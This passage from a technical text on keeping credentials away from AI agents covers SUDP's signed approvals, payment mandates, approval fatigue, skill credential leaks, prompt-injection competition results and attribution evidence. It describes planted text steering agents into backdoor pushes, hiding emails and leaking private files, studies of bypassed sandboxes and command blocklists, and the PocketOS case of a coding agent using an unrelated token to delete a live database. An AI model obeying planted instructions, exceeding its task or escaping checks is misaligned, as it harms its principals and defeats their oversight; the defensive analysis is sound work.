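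A thief who copies the instruction can only deliver it to the bank. Ana then gets the £40 that the developer wanted her to have, and the bank refuses the agent's copy when it arrives. The thief learns whom the developer pays, so the developer may prefer to keep the instruction private, but her money is safe. The agent can therefore carry the instruction without holding any secret, which satisfies the strong reading. The instruction is an operation-bound grant, which authorizes only one exactly described action and can usually be used only once, within a short time.

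### Why each detail matters

If the instruction didn't name a payee, the thief could fill in his own account. If it didn't state the amount, Ana could ask for £4,000. The instruction has to specify everything that affects what the bank does, including the account to debit and the currency.

Without the serial number, the bank couldn't tell a second copy of the instruction from a second payment the developer wanted. Ana could deliver the same signed text a hundred times and collect £4,000. The number also helps an honest agent whose connection drops before the bank answers. Zhou and Zhang point out that retrying an operation whose outcome is unknown can repeat it, but the serial number lets the agent safely send the instruction again.

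Without the expiry time, a thief could stop the agent's copy from arriving and keep his own. The developer would see that Ana hadn't been paid and send her the £40 some other way. Months later the thief could deliver his copy, and the bank would pay Ana again, because nobody had used serial number 7. An expiry time also lets the bank delete old serial numbers instead of keeping them forever.

Even with all these details, somebody who controls the agent can refuse to deliver the instruction, or choose when to deliver it before 18:00.

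GitHub can't accept an instruction like this because it expects a token. A custodian can check the developer's signed approval and then use the token to carry out the instruction.

### The Agent Secret Use problem

Yu and colleagues designed SUDP, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, to work this way. It addresses a problem they call Agent Secret Use. An untrusted agent must be able to cause operations that its principal has authorized, at a service that requires a secret, without ever gaining reusable authority (the ability to cause more than one operation there).

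An attacker wins by extracting the secret or by getting the service to do something the principal didn't authorize. The basic attacker controls the agent and the network, so he can read, change, block, reorder and resend messages. He can also ask the principal to approve anything. Stronger attackers can read the custodian's stored data, or its memory while it is handling a request.

Yu and colleagues list seven properties that a solution might have.

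| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Authorization verifiability | Every operation carried out traces back to an approval by the principal |
| Operation binding | An approval for one operation can't cause a different one |
| Use boundedness | Nobody can exceed the number of uses or the time she approved |
| Confidentiality if the agent is compromised | An attacker who takes over the agent doesn't get the secret |
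| Confidentiality if storage is breached | An attacker who copies the custodian's stored data doesn't get the secret |
| Confidentiality if memory is compromised | An attacker who reads the custodian's working memory doesn't get the secret |
| Rotation forward secrecy | A secret stolen in one period is no use in the periods before or after it |

A system solves the problem if the first four properties hold against the basic attacker. The other three protect against attacks on the custodian or the theft of keys.

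### One push, step by step

To set up SUDP, the developer registers a passkey, a private key that her phone uses only after checking her fingerprint, face or PIN. The custodian keeps the matching public key. It also stores her GitHub token in encrypted form, and only her phone can compute the key, *W*, that starts the process of unlocking it. The coding agent can then push its bug fix as follows:

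1. The agent makes its usual request, with the name of the token where the token would go. Software outside the agent turns this into an exact description, *o*: push commit X to the branch `fix` of the shop repository, using the GitHub token, once, before 18:00.
2. The custodian picks a fresh random number, *r*, which works once and expires within minutes. It sends *o* and *r* to the developer's phone.
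3. The phone displays *o*. The developer reads it and approves it with her fingerprint.
4. The phone computes β = H(label, *r*, H(*o*)), where H is a hash function and the label is a fixed text that marks this kind of approval. It signs β with the passkey, and in the same step it computes *W*.
5. The phone sends *o*, *r*, the signature and *W* to the custodian over an encrypted connection.
6. The custodian cancels *r*, even if a later check fails. It checks the expiry time, recomputes β from the *o* and *r* it received, and checks the signature against the result.
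7. If everything matches, the custodian uses *W* to unlock the token, pushes the commit to GitHub, and tells the agent the result.

Git names each commit by a hash of its contents, so "commit X" identifies the exact code. If *o* named only the branch, planted text could lead the agent to add code to that branch after the developer approved the push.

### Why a changed request fails

Suppose an attacker who wants to push to the live branch, `main`, changes *o* after the developer has approved it. The custodian hashes the changed description, gets a different β, and finds that the signature doesn't match. If the attacker changes *o* before it reaches the developer's phone, the phone displays `main` and she can refuse. Resending an old approval also fails, because the custodian has cancelled its *r*.

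Yu and colleagues turn this into a proof. Suppose the custodian accepts an approval that the phone never gave. If the phone never signed that β, the attacker has forged a signature. If the phone did sign it, but for a different *o* or *r*, he has found two inputs with the same hash. The attacker could also succeed if the custodian happened to pick the same *r* twice. The chance that he succeeds in any of these ways is at most

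*N* × ε₁ + ε₂ + *q*² / 2^λ

where *N* is the number of registered passkeys, ε₁ is the chance of forging a signature for one of them, ε₂ is the chance of finding two inputs with the same hash, *q* is the number of requests, and λ is the length of *r* in bits. With a billion requests and a 128-bit *r*, the last term is about 3 × 10⁻²¹.

The agent needs no secret for any of this. A stranger could propose a push too, but nothing would happen unless the developer approved it. The custodian does need a protected channel for returning private results, such as the text of an email.

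### Why the grant must stay confidential

The developer could have sent the £40 instruction on a postcard. The message from her phone to the custodian is different because it contains *W*. (The proof lets the attacker see the rest of the message, including the signature.)

*W* also unlocks more than the push needs. The custodian encrypts all the developer's credentials under a single key and stores that key in a form that *W* unlocks, so somebody with *W* and a copy of the custodian's storage could decrypt every credential. *W* is useless without the storage, but it changes only when the custodian re-encrypts the store, for example because the developer has added or replaced a credential. A thief who copied *W* today could use it on storage he stole next week if the custodian hadn't re-encrypted the store in between.

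The benefit is that a thief who steals only the storage can't read any of it. A simpler custodian could store the token in usable form and accept signed approvals that aren't secret, but then anyone who stole its storage could use the token. Confidentiality is therefore needed to protect the stored credentials, not to approve one operation at a time.

If the phone can't reach the custodian directly, the agent can carry the message, encrypted so that only the custodian can read it. The phone must first be certain that it has the custodian's real public key, because an attacker who substituted his own key would receive *W*.

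### What the proofs cover

Yu and colleagues claim that SUDP has six of the seven properties. The exception is keeping credentials confidential if memory is compromised, because the custodian has to decrypt them to use them, and an attacker inside it can read them then. Yu and colleagues would close this gap by running the custodian in secure hardware.

The proofs assume that the signatures, hashes and encryption are sound, that the phone and its connection to the custodian are secure, and that the custodian follows the rules and keeps accurate records. The surrounding software must also ensure that the description includes every detail that affects what the service does, that the phone displays it faithfully, and that nothing that matters changes after the approval. Some of the results follow almost directly from the assumptions. For example, the proof that the custodian keeps to the approved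 number of uses assumes that the custodian is honest and counts each use.

Rotation forward secrecy also depends on the service. The custodian can re-encrypt the developer's token under new keys, but a thief who already has the token can keep using it until GitHub revokes it. Yu and colleagues wrote the proofs by hand and left automated checking to future work.

In 100 runs on one machine, they found that SUDP added an average of 0.76 milliseconds to a call, which took 0.45 milliseconds when made directly with a token and 1.21 through SUDP. They simulated the phone in software and left out the time a person needs to read and approve the request. A developer who took five seconds to do this would add more than 6,000 times as much delay as the protocol, and if she were asleep, the agent would have to wait until she woke up.

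She also needs a device whose passkeys can compute *W*, and not all passkeys can. If she loses every registered device, nobody can recover her stored credentials, so she should register a spare.

### How the designers rate other systems

Yu and colleagues compare SUDP with ten alternatives. The first is giving the agent a token. Four others (HashiCorp Vault, Aegis, a proxy for Anthropic's Agent SDK, and IronClaw) mainly store credentials or keep them away from the agent. The remaining five, including South and colleagues' three-token design, Authenticated Delegation, mainly record who has delegated what to an agent. The table gives the ratings for the four properties needed to solve the problem. "Conditional" means that a system is claimed to have the property but relies for it on something outside the system or on an optional way of deploying the system.

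| System | Keeps the secret from a compromised agent | Traces approval to the principal | Binds approval to one operation | Enforces limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token given to the agent | No | No | No | No |
| HashiCorp Vault | No | Conditional | No | No |
| Aegis | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent SDK proxy | Conditional | No | No | No |
| IronClaw | Yes | No | No | No |
| Authenticated Delegation | No | Conditional | No | No |
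| SAGA | No | Yes | Conditional | No |
| OIDC-A | No | Conditional | No | No |
| HDP | No | Yes | No | Conditional |
| Agentic JWT | No | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| SUDP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SUDP's designers made these ratings themselves, based on public documentation and on properties they defined for the problem SUDP was built to solve. They say the table isn't a general ranking of security, and a "no" means only that a system doesn't establish the property as they define it. The ratings are slightly too favorable to SUDP. It gets full marks for rotation forward secrecy even though this depends on the service revoking old secrets, which looks like the kind of outside help that makes other systems "conditional". The table also leaves out the bank approval systems that the designers consider closest to their own.

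The systems that keep the token from the agent don't require the principal to approve a specific operation, and those that record her approval leave the agent with something it can reuse. A developer could probably get much of SUDP's protection by combining one system of each kind.

### Does a standing grant bring the problem back?

SUDP lets the principal approve a fixed number of uses, or unlimited uses until an expiry time, so not every request requires a fingerprint. Yu and colleagues suggest these standing grants for frequent, low-risk actions such as reading an inbox, and for the key the agent uses to call its own language model.

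A standing grant lets the agent cause more than one operation, which sounds like reusable authority. Yu and colleagues can reply that the agent never holds the secret or anything derived from it that the service accepts, and their definition mentions only those two routes to reusable authority. But until the grant expires, an attacker who controls the agent has the same power as he would have through an ordinary custodian that enforced the same limits.

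Standing grants weaken SUDP in other ways too. A stranger's request is harmless if the developer has to approve it, but may not be if she has already approved every request of that kind. So the custodian once again needs a way to recognise the agent, through a private channel or a secret. It also has to keep *W* for as long as the grant lasts, because it can't go back to her phone for each request. An attacker who can read the custodian's memory then has all afternoon to find *W*, instead of a few milliseconds.

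Reading an inbox can also be risky. An attacker could ask another website to reset the developer's password, then use the agent to read the email containing the reset link. Yu and colleagues warn that a service's reply may contain something that gives the agent more authority. They also say that if the agent asks the custodian to sign a message, the approval must specify the exact message and who may rely on it. Otherwise, the agent could present the signature somewhere else.

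For a longer task, the principal can instead use one signature to approve an ordered list of exact operations. She makes only one decision and the attacker gets no extra operations, but the agent must know every step in advance.

### When the screen and the request disagree

The developer approves what she sees on the screen, but her phone signs the underlying bytes. If the agent controls the screen, it can show "£40 to Ana" while she signs a payment of £4,000 to someone else, and the signature will be valid. SUDP therefore requires a trusted program on her side to display the complete operation, always in the same way. An approval button that the agent draws in its own chat window doesn't meet this requirement.

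This problem is older than AI agents. *Provable Authority* (2026), by Blackburn, Hines and colleagues at ChainIT, describes a company where two people approve a payment on a screen, but the file the company later sends to the bank doesn't match what the screen showed. ChainIT sells a system that makes each approval depend on a hash of the exact transaction, including the payer, payee, amount, currency and fees.

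The two ends must also encode the operation in the same way. If a program joins the account number and the amount with nothing between them, paying £345 to account 12 and paying £45 to account 123 both become "12345". They then have the same hash, so an approval for one works for the other. Two programs can also read the same bytes differently. If a message contains two amounts, the phone might display the first while the custodian pays the second. To prevent these problems, the format must allow only one encoding of each operation, and the software at both ends must reject anything else.

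A truthful description can still be hard to judge. "Commit X" identifies the code exactly, but the developer can't tell from a hash whether the code is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py`, where approval permits whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show only the raw command on a single line.

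### Approving by habit

SUDP carries out a dangerous operation if the developer approves it. In the proofs, the principal approves every request she receives, because the model does not cover her judgement. The theorem therefore holds even if she approves requests without reading them.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. They found that 64% often did so for at least one kind. The proportion for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

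Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were about as likely as the others to often approve some kind of action without close review (61% compared with 67%, a gap small enough to be chance). Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents.

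These answers are self-reported, but people have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness, so the true figures may well be higher. The sample doesn't represent developers in general. It's also unclear from the survey whether the actions respondents approved with little scrutiny were harmful, or whether closer review would have caught the harmful ones.

The number of prompts probably explains part of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, of which 80 involve automatic approval. Some users switch it on because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent. One interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent then tried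 another approach. An attacker who controls an agent could deliberately keep making new proposals until the developer was tired or distracted enough to approve one.

None of this research tested SUDP. A fingerprint check might make people stop and think, or they might still approve requests out of habit, only slightly more slowly. Yu and colleagues say the burden of approval still needs to be measured in realistic work.

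A better display may help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve four kinds of action without close review, including reading sensitive files and running destructive commands. This is only a correlation, and careful people may both inspect diffs and review actions closely. But it would make sense for the phone to show the developer the changed lines and whether she can undo the push, as well as the commit's hash.

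Asking users less often would also help, if the remaining questions are the important ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies people without a software background who write reusable rules in plain language. The agent's software asks them only about actions that need a decision under those rules. The rules are in effect standing grants, and their safety depends on how well people write them.

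### Payments with a signed mandate

Payments suit this kind of approval unusually well because a person can understand "£40 to Ana Silva" at a glance. The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, PSD2, already has a rule for online payments called dynamic linking, under which the customer's approval must be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates it. Yu and colleagues consider systems that use dynamic linking the closest to their own, but point out that these systems assume the customer deals directly with a trusted app and not through an agent. An approval that specifies only the amount and the payee also doesn't cover the goods, so it would still be valid if the agent ordered the wrong shoes from the right shop at the right price.

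Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, also covers the goods. Google has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, to be developed as a standard, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Mastercard has contributed a related design for recording what a user approved. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is also working on a way to let the companies involved in a payment see what the consumer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

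AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how a purchase works when the user is present:

1. The shop signs a description of the order and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent prepares two documents, each tied to a hash of that order. The Checkout Mandate authorizes the purchase and the Payment Mandate authorizes the payment.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code with no language model involved, shows the order and payment to the user, who signs the mandates.
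4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the company that holds the user's payment details. The company checks it and gives the agent a payment credential.
5. The agent gives the credential and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the order is the one it signed, and its payment processor checks that the credential is valid for that order.

The user has approved one exact purchase, much like the £40 instruction. The payment credential does pass through the agent, so if the processor skipped the last check, a thief might be able to use the credential for a different order.

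AP2 also has a mode for when the user is away. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example "buy these shoes for me when the price drops below $100". The user signs open mandates, which contain her conditions and the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the final mandates with its private key, and the shop and the payment companies check them against her conditions. This is close to the certificate method of 2002 and likewise satisfies only the weak reading, because the agent has a key that a thief could copy.

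It also raises the old question of how many times the agent can buy. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt was rejected. But the agent has to apply this rule itself, and an attacker may control the agent. The bank checked the serial number on the £40 instruction against its own records, so a misbehaving agent couldn't get around the check. A shop can't see what the agent has bought elsewhere, so the company that holds the payment details or the card network would have to keep count. Otherwise, a compromised agent could buy the shoes from several shops before the mandate expired.

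Blackburn and colleagues propose a system that sets aside part of the user's budget before it issues a single-use credential for a payment, so two requests that arrive together can't both spend the same money.

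## What withholding the secret prevents and what it leaves

Few developers will want to approve every push with a fingerprint. Most will probably prefer a custodian that attaches the token to any request its standing rules allow. The agent can't copy the token, but it can still get the custodian to use it. Yu and colleagues require a solution to have four properties, only one of which is about copying. The other three are about misuse.

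Suppose that until 18:00 the custodian's rules let the agent read all the developer's repositories, push to the `fix` branch of the shop repository, and comment on that repository's issues, where anyone can report a problem. The table shows what an attacker could do if the token were in the sandbox, and what changes when the custodian holds it.

| Harm | Example with the token in the sandbox | When the custodian holds the token |
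|---|---|---|
| Copying the credential | The agent sends the token to a stranger | Stops, if the agent can't reach another copy |
| Use after the session ends | The stranger pushes code the following week | Stops, unless the rules let the agent create another way in |
| Use outside the task | The agent deletes a different repository | Shrinks to what the rules allow |
| Untraceable transfer to others | The stranger sells the token | Shrinks, because others must go through the agent and the custodian can log each request |
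| Misuse during the session | The agent pushes a back door to `fix` | Remains |
| Relaying a stranger's requests | The agent looks things up for someone who posts an issue | Remains, within the rules |
| Disclosure of data the agent may read | The agent posts private source code in a comment | Remains |

The custodian's rules largely determine whether a stranger can come back after the session. GitHub lets people with enough control over a repository register keys that can push to it. If the custodian allowed such a request, a stranger could put his own public key in the README and get the agent to register it. The following week he could push with the matching private key, even though the developer's token had never left the custodian. The rules therefore have to refuse requests that create new access, such as adding keys or inviting collaborators.

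Withholding the secret from an agent can leave in place worse harms than it prevents. A developer can revoke a stolen token in a minute, but she can't take back private source code that a stranger has read.

### The confused deputy

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes a program that did serious damage without anyone stealing anything. In the late 1970s he worked at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and users could name a file where it should write debugging information. It also kept a file in SYSX, called STAT, that recorded which language features people used, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to files in that directory.

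The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. One user gave BILL as the name of his debugging file. The operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The user never had permission to write to BILL. He knew the file's name, and the compiler supplied the permission. Tymshare could not have prevented this by hiding a password, because the attack didn't involve one.

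Hardy explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse to write debugging information in SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could reject the file name BILL, but the directory contained other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare let programs choose between their own permission and the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of permission, and the rules for opening a file grew until they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

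Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters" and can't keep their permissions apart. His solution is capabilities. The compiler gets one for STAT, and instead of naming the debugging file, the user passes the compiler a capability for it. A user who can't write to BILL has no capability for that file to pass on.

An agent that obeys a planted README is in much the same position as the compiler. The stranger who planted it supplies the instruction, as the user supplied the file name, and the agent supplies the developer's permission. The request comes from the right process and is within the rules, so the custodian carries out the push. Yu and colleagues describe their problem as a confused deputy problem with the added condition that the deputy must not gain reusable authority.

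Hardy's solution is harder to apply to an agent. The compiler wrote its statistics and its debugging information in separate steps, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A language model's requests all come from one mixed context, so a programmer can't separate them like that. Software outside the model can still give fewer permissions to an agent that reads strangers' text, as CapScope does with its test runner. But planted text can also change what the agent is trying to do, so an agent whose only capability is for the branch `fix` can still put a back door in that branch.

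### Acting for a stranger

An agent can become a forwarder, like the one that Alice placed between Bob and Carol, for somebody its principal has never heard of:

1. A stranger posts an issue in the shop repository that asks for a file from one of the developer's private repositories.
2. The agent reads the issue and requests the file.
3. The custodian recognises the agent, adds the token and returns the file.
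4. The agent posts the contents in a public reply.

The stranger has read a private file without obtaining the token, and he can ask for another file. A rule against sharing credentials can't prevent this, because the agent hasn't shared any. The leak requires only that the agent can use the service and communicate with the stranger. In the same way, an employee who never lends out her office pass can still fetch documents for someone waiting at the door.

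Isolation helps by cutting off communication between the stranger and the agent. The stranger must get text to the agent to give it orders, and must get text back to receive private data. A firewall that blocks unknown websites closes some routes, but in this example both messages travel through GitHub, which the agent has to reach to do its work. GitHub's own agent system restricts this route by holding back the agent's replies until other software has checked them.

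The developer could also split the work between two agents, one that reads public issues but has no access to private repositories, and one that has private access but reads nothing written by strangers. This works only if little can pass between them. If the first agent writes a free-text summary for the second, the summary can include a stranger's instructions. If it can pass on only an issue number and a category from a fixed list, there is little room for instructions, but the second agent can't read the bug report it is supposed to act on.

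Isolation also has to withstand an agent that is trying to get around it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on this and related problems. One group of researchers tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found ways around 69% to 98.6% of them, depending on the kind of bypass. Another group found that capable models could discover and exploit known kinds of weakness in containers. Rashidi also describes a flaw, since repaired, in software that many sandboxes use. A file descriptor for a directory on the host machine leaked into containers, so a malicious container could reach the host's files. The descriptor gave access because it was in the wrong process's table, even though it wasn't a secret.

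Controlling what an agent's machine sends over the network is one of the main defences against relaying, but only one of the 39 papers is mainly about it.

### How often skills leak credentials

The audit that found leaks in 520 agent skills gives some idea of how much withholding credentials would help. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace. They searched each skill's instructions and code for signs of risky credential handling, which narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates.

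They then ran each candidate with a coding agent in a sandbox that contained fake credentials. The agent used each skill for an ordinary task three times, and three more times with a malicious instruction planted in something it had to read. Suspicious behaviour appeared in 1,427 skills. Three researchers reviewed them all and confirmed the 520 cases, judging 437 careless and 83 malicious.

In 237 of the careless skills, the problem appeared mainly when the researchers planted an instruction. The other 283 confirmed skills, both careless and malicious, showed signs of a leak in at least two of the three ordinary runs. Many leaks therefore don't need an attacker.

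Of the 1,371 faults in careless skills, 1,007 exposed information through program output, typically because the author had left in a line that printed a token for debugging. Such a line is a minor risk on a programmer's own machine, but agent software feeds the output into the model's context, where a planted instruction can get the model to reveal the token.

Withholding the user's credentials would prevent many of these leaks, because a skill can't print a token it never receives. It wouldn't help with the 107 skills whose authors had written credentials into the published code. Even after authors removed these credentials from the original repositories, they remained in more than 50 independent copies. Withholding would help only partly with the malicious skills, because 55 of the 83 contained ways for an attacker to run commands on the user's machine or control it remotely. An attacker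 with that control can send requests through the custodian while the session lasts.

Chen and colleagues studied only one marketplace. Their code search didn't follow a credential after the program copied it to another variable, so they probably missed some leaks. They also counted every published skill equally, regardless of how many people use it.

Some leaks don't involve a skill or a persuaded model. Rashidi confirmed in the US government's vulnerability database that an earlier version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a flaw that let a malicious repository extract data, including the user's Anthropic API key. The repository could do this before the user had said whether she trusted it.

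### How often planted text works

Withholding the secret does not prevent the last three harms in the table, so it matters how often an attacker can take over an agent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They planted text in an email, file or web page that the agent was reading. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent carry out a particular harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer.

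About 3% of attempts succeeded, 8,648 in total. Every model failed sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In one scenario, a user asks her assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted message tells the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant can do this with the access it already has, so the attacker doesn't need a password. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions close to the agent's normal work. A custodian that allowed the normal work would probably have allowed many of the harmful actions too.

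Unlike most attackers, the participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. But the rates are per attempt, and an attacker can plant text in a thousand repositories with little more effort than in one.

An attack's chance of success depends heavily on the agent's environment and on how many times the attacker tries. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, and extra safeguards reduced it only to 57.1%.

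Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against it 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures come from Anthropic's report on the model, and the browser result is for Anthropic's software. Other companies have published less. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents and found a single score for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, based on known attacks, and none for Google's Gemini 3 models.

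If these results hold up outside the tests, the remaining harms will become much rarer. A custodian will still be necessary, because agents can also misuse credentials when nobody is attacking them.

### The token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Claude Opus 4.6.

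Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing routine work when it found that a credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says Railway never warned him that the token could also delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds and included the backups stored in the same volume.

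*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, confirms that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make that choice obvious. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website could reverse the deletion within 48 hours, but when a program sent the same command, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to programs as well, as Tom's Hardware also reported.

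Crane and Railway had reasons to disagree about who was to blame, so their agreement about the token is fairly strong evidence. The agent's written "confession" that it guessed the deletion would affect only a test system is weaker evidence, because a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards even if it is inaccurate.

Nobody had deliberately given the agent this token, but the agent could read a file that contained it. Without access to that file or any other copy, it couldn't have sent the deletion command. Withholding a secret therefore means removing old tokens from every file the agent can read, as well as putting the current one in a vault.

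But a custodian that held the same token and forwarded every request to Railway would also have deleted the database. To prevent that, it would have needed a rule allowing only changes to domains. A narrower Railway token might not have been enough, because the types Abdelwahab describes limit which workspaces or projects a token covers, and he mentions none limited to domains. Railway also lets outside apps request more detailed permissions through OAuth. The 48-hour delay would have limited the damage whoever held the token.

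The PocketOS case was extreme, but agents often do things nobody asked for. Rashidi cites measurements of harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and notes that none of the access-control papers in the survey addresses them.

### Does it matter what the agent holds?

Some specialists in identity management argue that the focus should be on the task rather than the credential. A credential determines what its holder can do and for how long, but it doesn't record why. Suppose the developer decides at 14:00 that she no longer wants the bug fix. The custodian's permission still runs until 18:00, so the agent can keep pushing code for the cancelled task. Issuing a new token every hour won't help, because each new token also works for the cancelled task. On this view, the system needs a separate record of the task that states its purpose, who ordered it, what must remain true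 while it continues, and what ends it.

Anthropic's engineers describe narrow permissions as an obvious precaution, but one that "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token". They expect Claude to become more capable and don't want to depend on that assumption, so they moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach.

The table supports Anthropic's position on copying, later use and transfer to others. An attacker can't use a token he never gets, however capable the model he controls. But the custodian's rules still rely on the assumption. Someone has to decide which requests are safe, and a more capable model may find a harmful use for a request that looked innocent, such as registering a key. The developer also has to choose narrow permissions after moving the token, and she may choose badly.

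The argument about purpose is strongest when an agent uses its authority outside the task. A check on purpose could have stopped the PocketOS agent from using a token meant for managing domains to delete a database. It could also stop an honest agent from continuing work that nobody wants. Rashidi describes a system that already does part of this by giving an agent permissions for each subtask and withdrawing them as soon as the subtask closes.

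Purpose is less useful against planted text. A back door in the branch `fix` arrives as part of the bug fix the developer asked for. Someone also has to notice when a task has ended and judge whether each request serves the task. If a language model makes that judgement, planted text may mislead it too.

What the agent holds still matters. A thief who copies the agent's token can use it directly at GitHub, and a record of the developer's purpose somewhere else won't stop him. If only the custodian has the token, every request that uses it has to go through a program that can check whether the task is still open. Enforcing a purpose at a service that checks only tokens therefore requires keeping the token away from the agent first.

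## When the evidence shows that an act was the principal's

Suppose the token never left the custodian, but a back door still appeared in the branch `fix`. A customer of the developer's shop lost data because of it and wants to know whether the developer is responsible. GitHub's records show that a request with the developer's token pushed the code at 14:12. The developer says she never asked for it.

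The customer needs to know whether the agent, the custodian or a person with another copy of the token caused the push. He also needs to know who authorized it, and what he could prove to a third party, such as an insurer, who trusts neither him nor the developer. An answer to one of these questions may not answer the others. The developer may accept the custodian's log as evidence that the agent requested the push, but the customer has no reason to believe a log she could have edited. A signed approval may prove that the developer authorized the push without showing whether she or the agent sent it.

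Courts have their own rules about when an agent's act binds its principal, but they too have to start from evidence of what happened.

### Seven conditions for attribution

An outsider has good grounds to attribute an agent's act to its principal if seven conditions hold.

| Condition | What could happen without it | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The principal made an identifiable grant | Anyone could claim to act for her | Her signature, or a trusted log of her decision |
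| The act was within the grant's terms | Permission to push to `fix` could pass for permission to delete the repository | The signed terms, compared with the target service's log |
| The records distinguish the agent from the principal | Nobody could tell whether she acted herself | The agent's own signature, or a log kept by whatever identified the agent |
| Nobody else could have produced the same evidence | A thief, or the other side in the dispute, could have made it | A private key that only one party has, or a log that the parties can't write to |
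| The record is intact | Somebody could have changed the amount | A signature on the record, or a log that reveals changes |
| The grant and the keys were valid at the time | The agent could have used a grant that she had cancelled | A signed timestamp and a log of cancellations |
| The principal could know what she was granting | Her signature could be on something she never saw | A truthful display, with a record of what it showed |

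The last condition doesn't require her to have read what she approved. If it did, a principal who approves everything unread, as many developers do, could avoid responsibility. But the permission must have been what it appeared to be. Crane's Railway token probably fails this test if, as he says, nobody warned him what it could delete.

A grant can be genuine but out of date. Blackburn and colleagues mention a finance director whose company has since changed what she may approve. In their design, the record of a grant never changes, but anyone who relies on it must check that the grant is still in force. The design also keeps each version of the rules so a later reviewer can tell which one applied.

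Signatures need reliable dates too. An agent's key may expire within an hour, but a dispute may begin a year later. By then someone may have stolen the key, or broken it if it was short. They could then put an old date on a new signature. Borselius and colleagues describe the usual remedy, in which a timestamping service signs the agent's signature together with the time. This proves that the signature existed before the key expired.

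### Who has to sign, and who has to keep the log

None of these conditions requires the agent to hold the principal's key. The principal signs the grant herself, and the agent only has to deliver it. The remaining evidence comes from other people's signatures and from logs.

Giving the agent the principal's key would defeat two of the conditions. The records would no longer distinguish the agent from the principal, because their signatures would be identical. More than one party could also produce the evidence, including evidence of the grant itself. The agent, or a thief who took the key from it, could sign a new grant and backdate it.

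A signature is good evidence as long as the private key stayed with the signer, but relying on a log means trusting whoever keeps it.

On the strong reading, where the agent holds no secret, the principal can sign, but evidence about the agent has to come from a log. An impostor could send the same messages as the agent, so a copy of them doesn't prove to an outsider who sent them. The kernel can identify the process that made a request, but the customer sees only a record that somebody made afterwards.

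Some secrets don't give an outsider evidence either. A code host that issues macaroons can check that a request carries the right *t*₂. But it can't prove to anyone else that the helper sent the request, because it has the key *K* and could have computed *t*₂ itself.

A log can at least reveal later changes if each entry includes a hash that covers everything before it:

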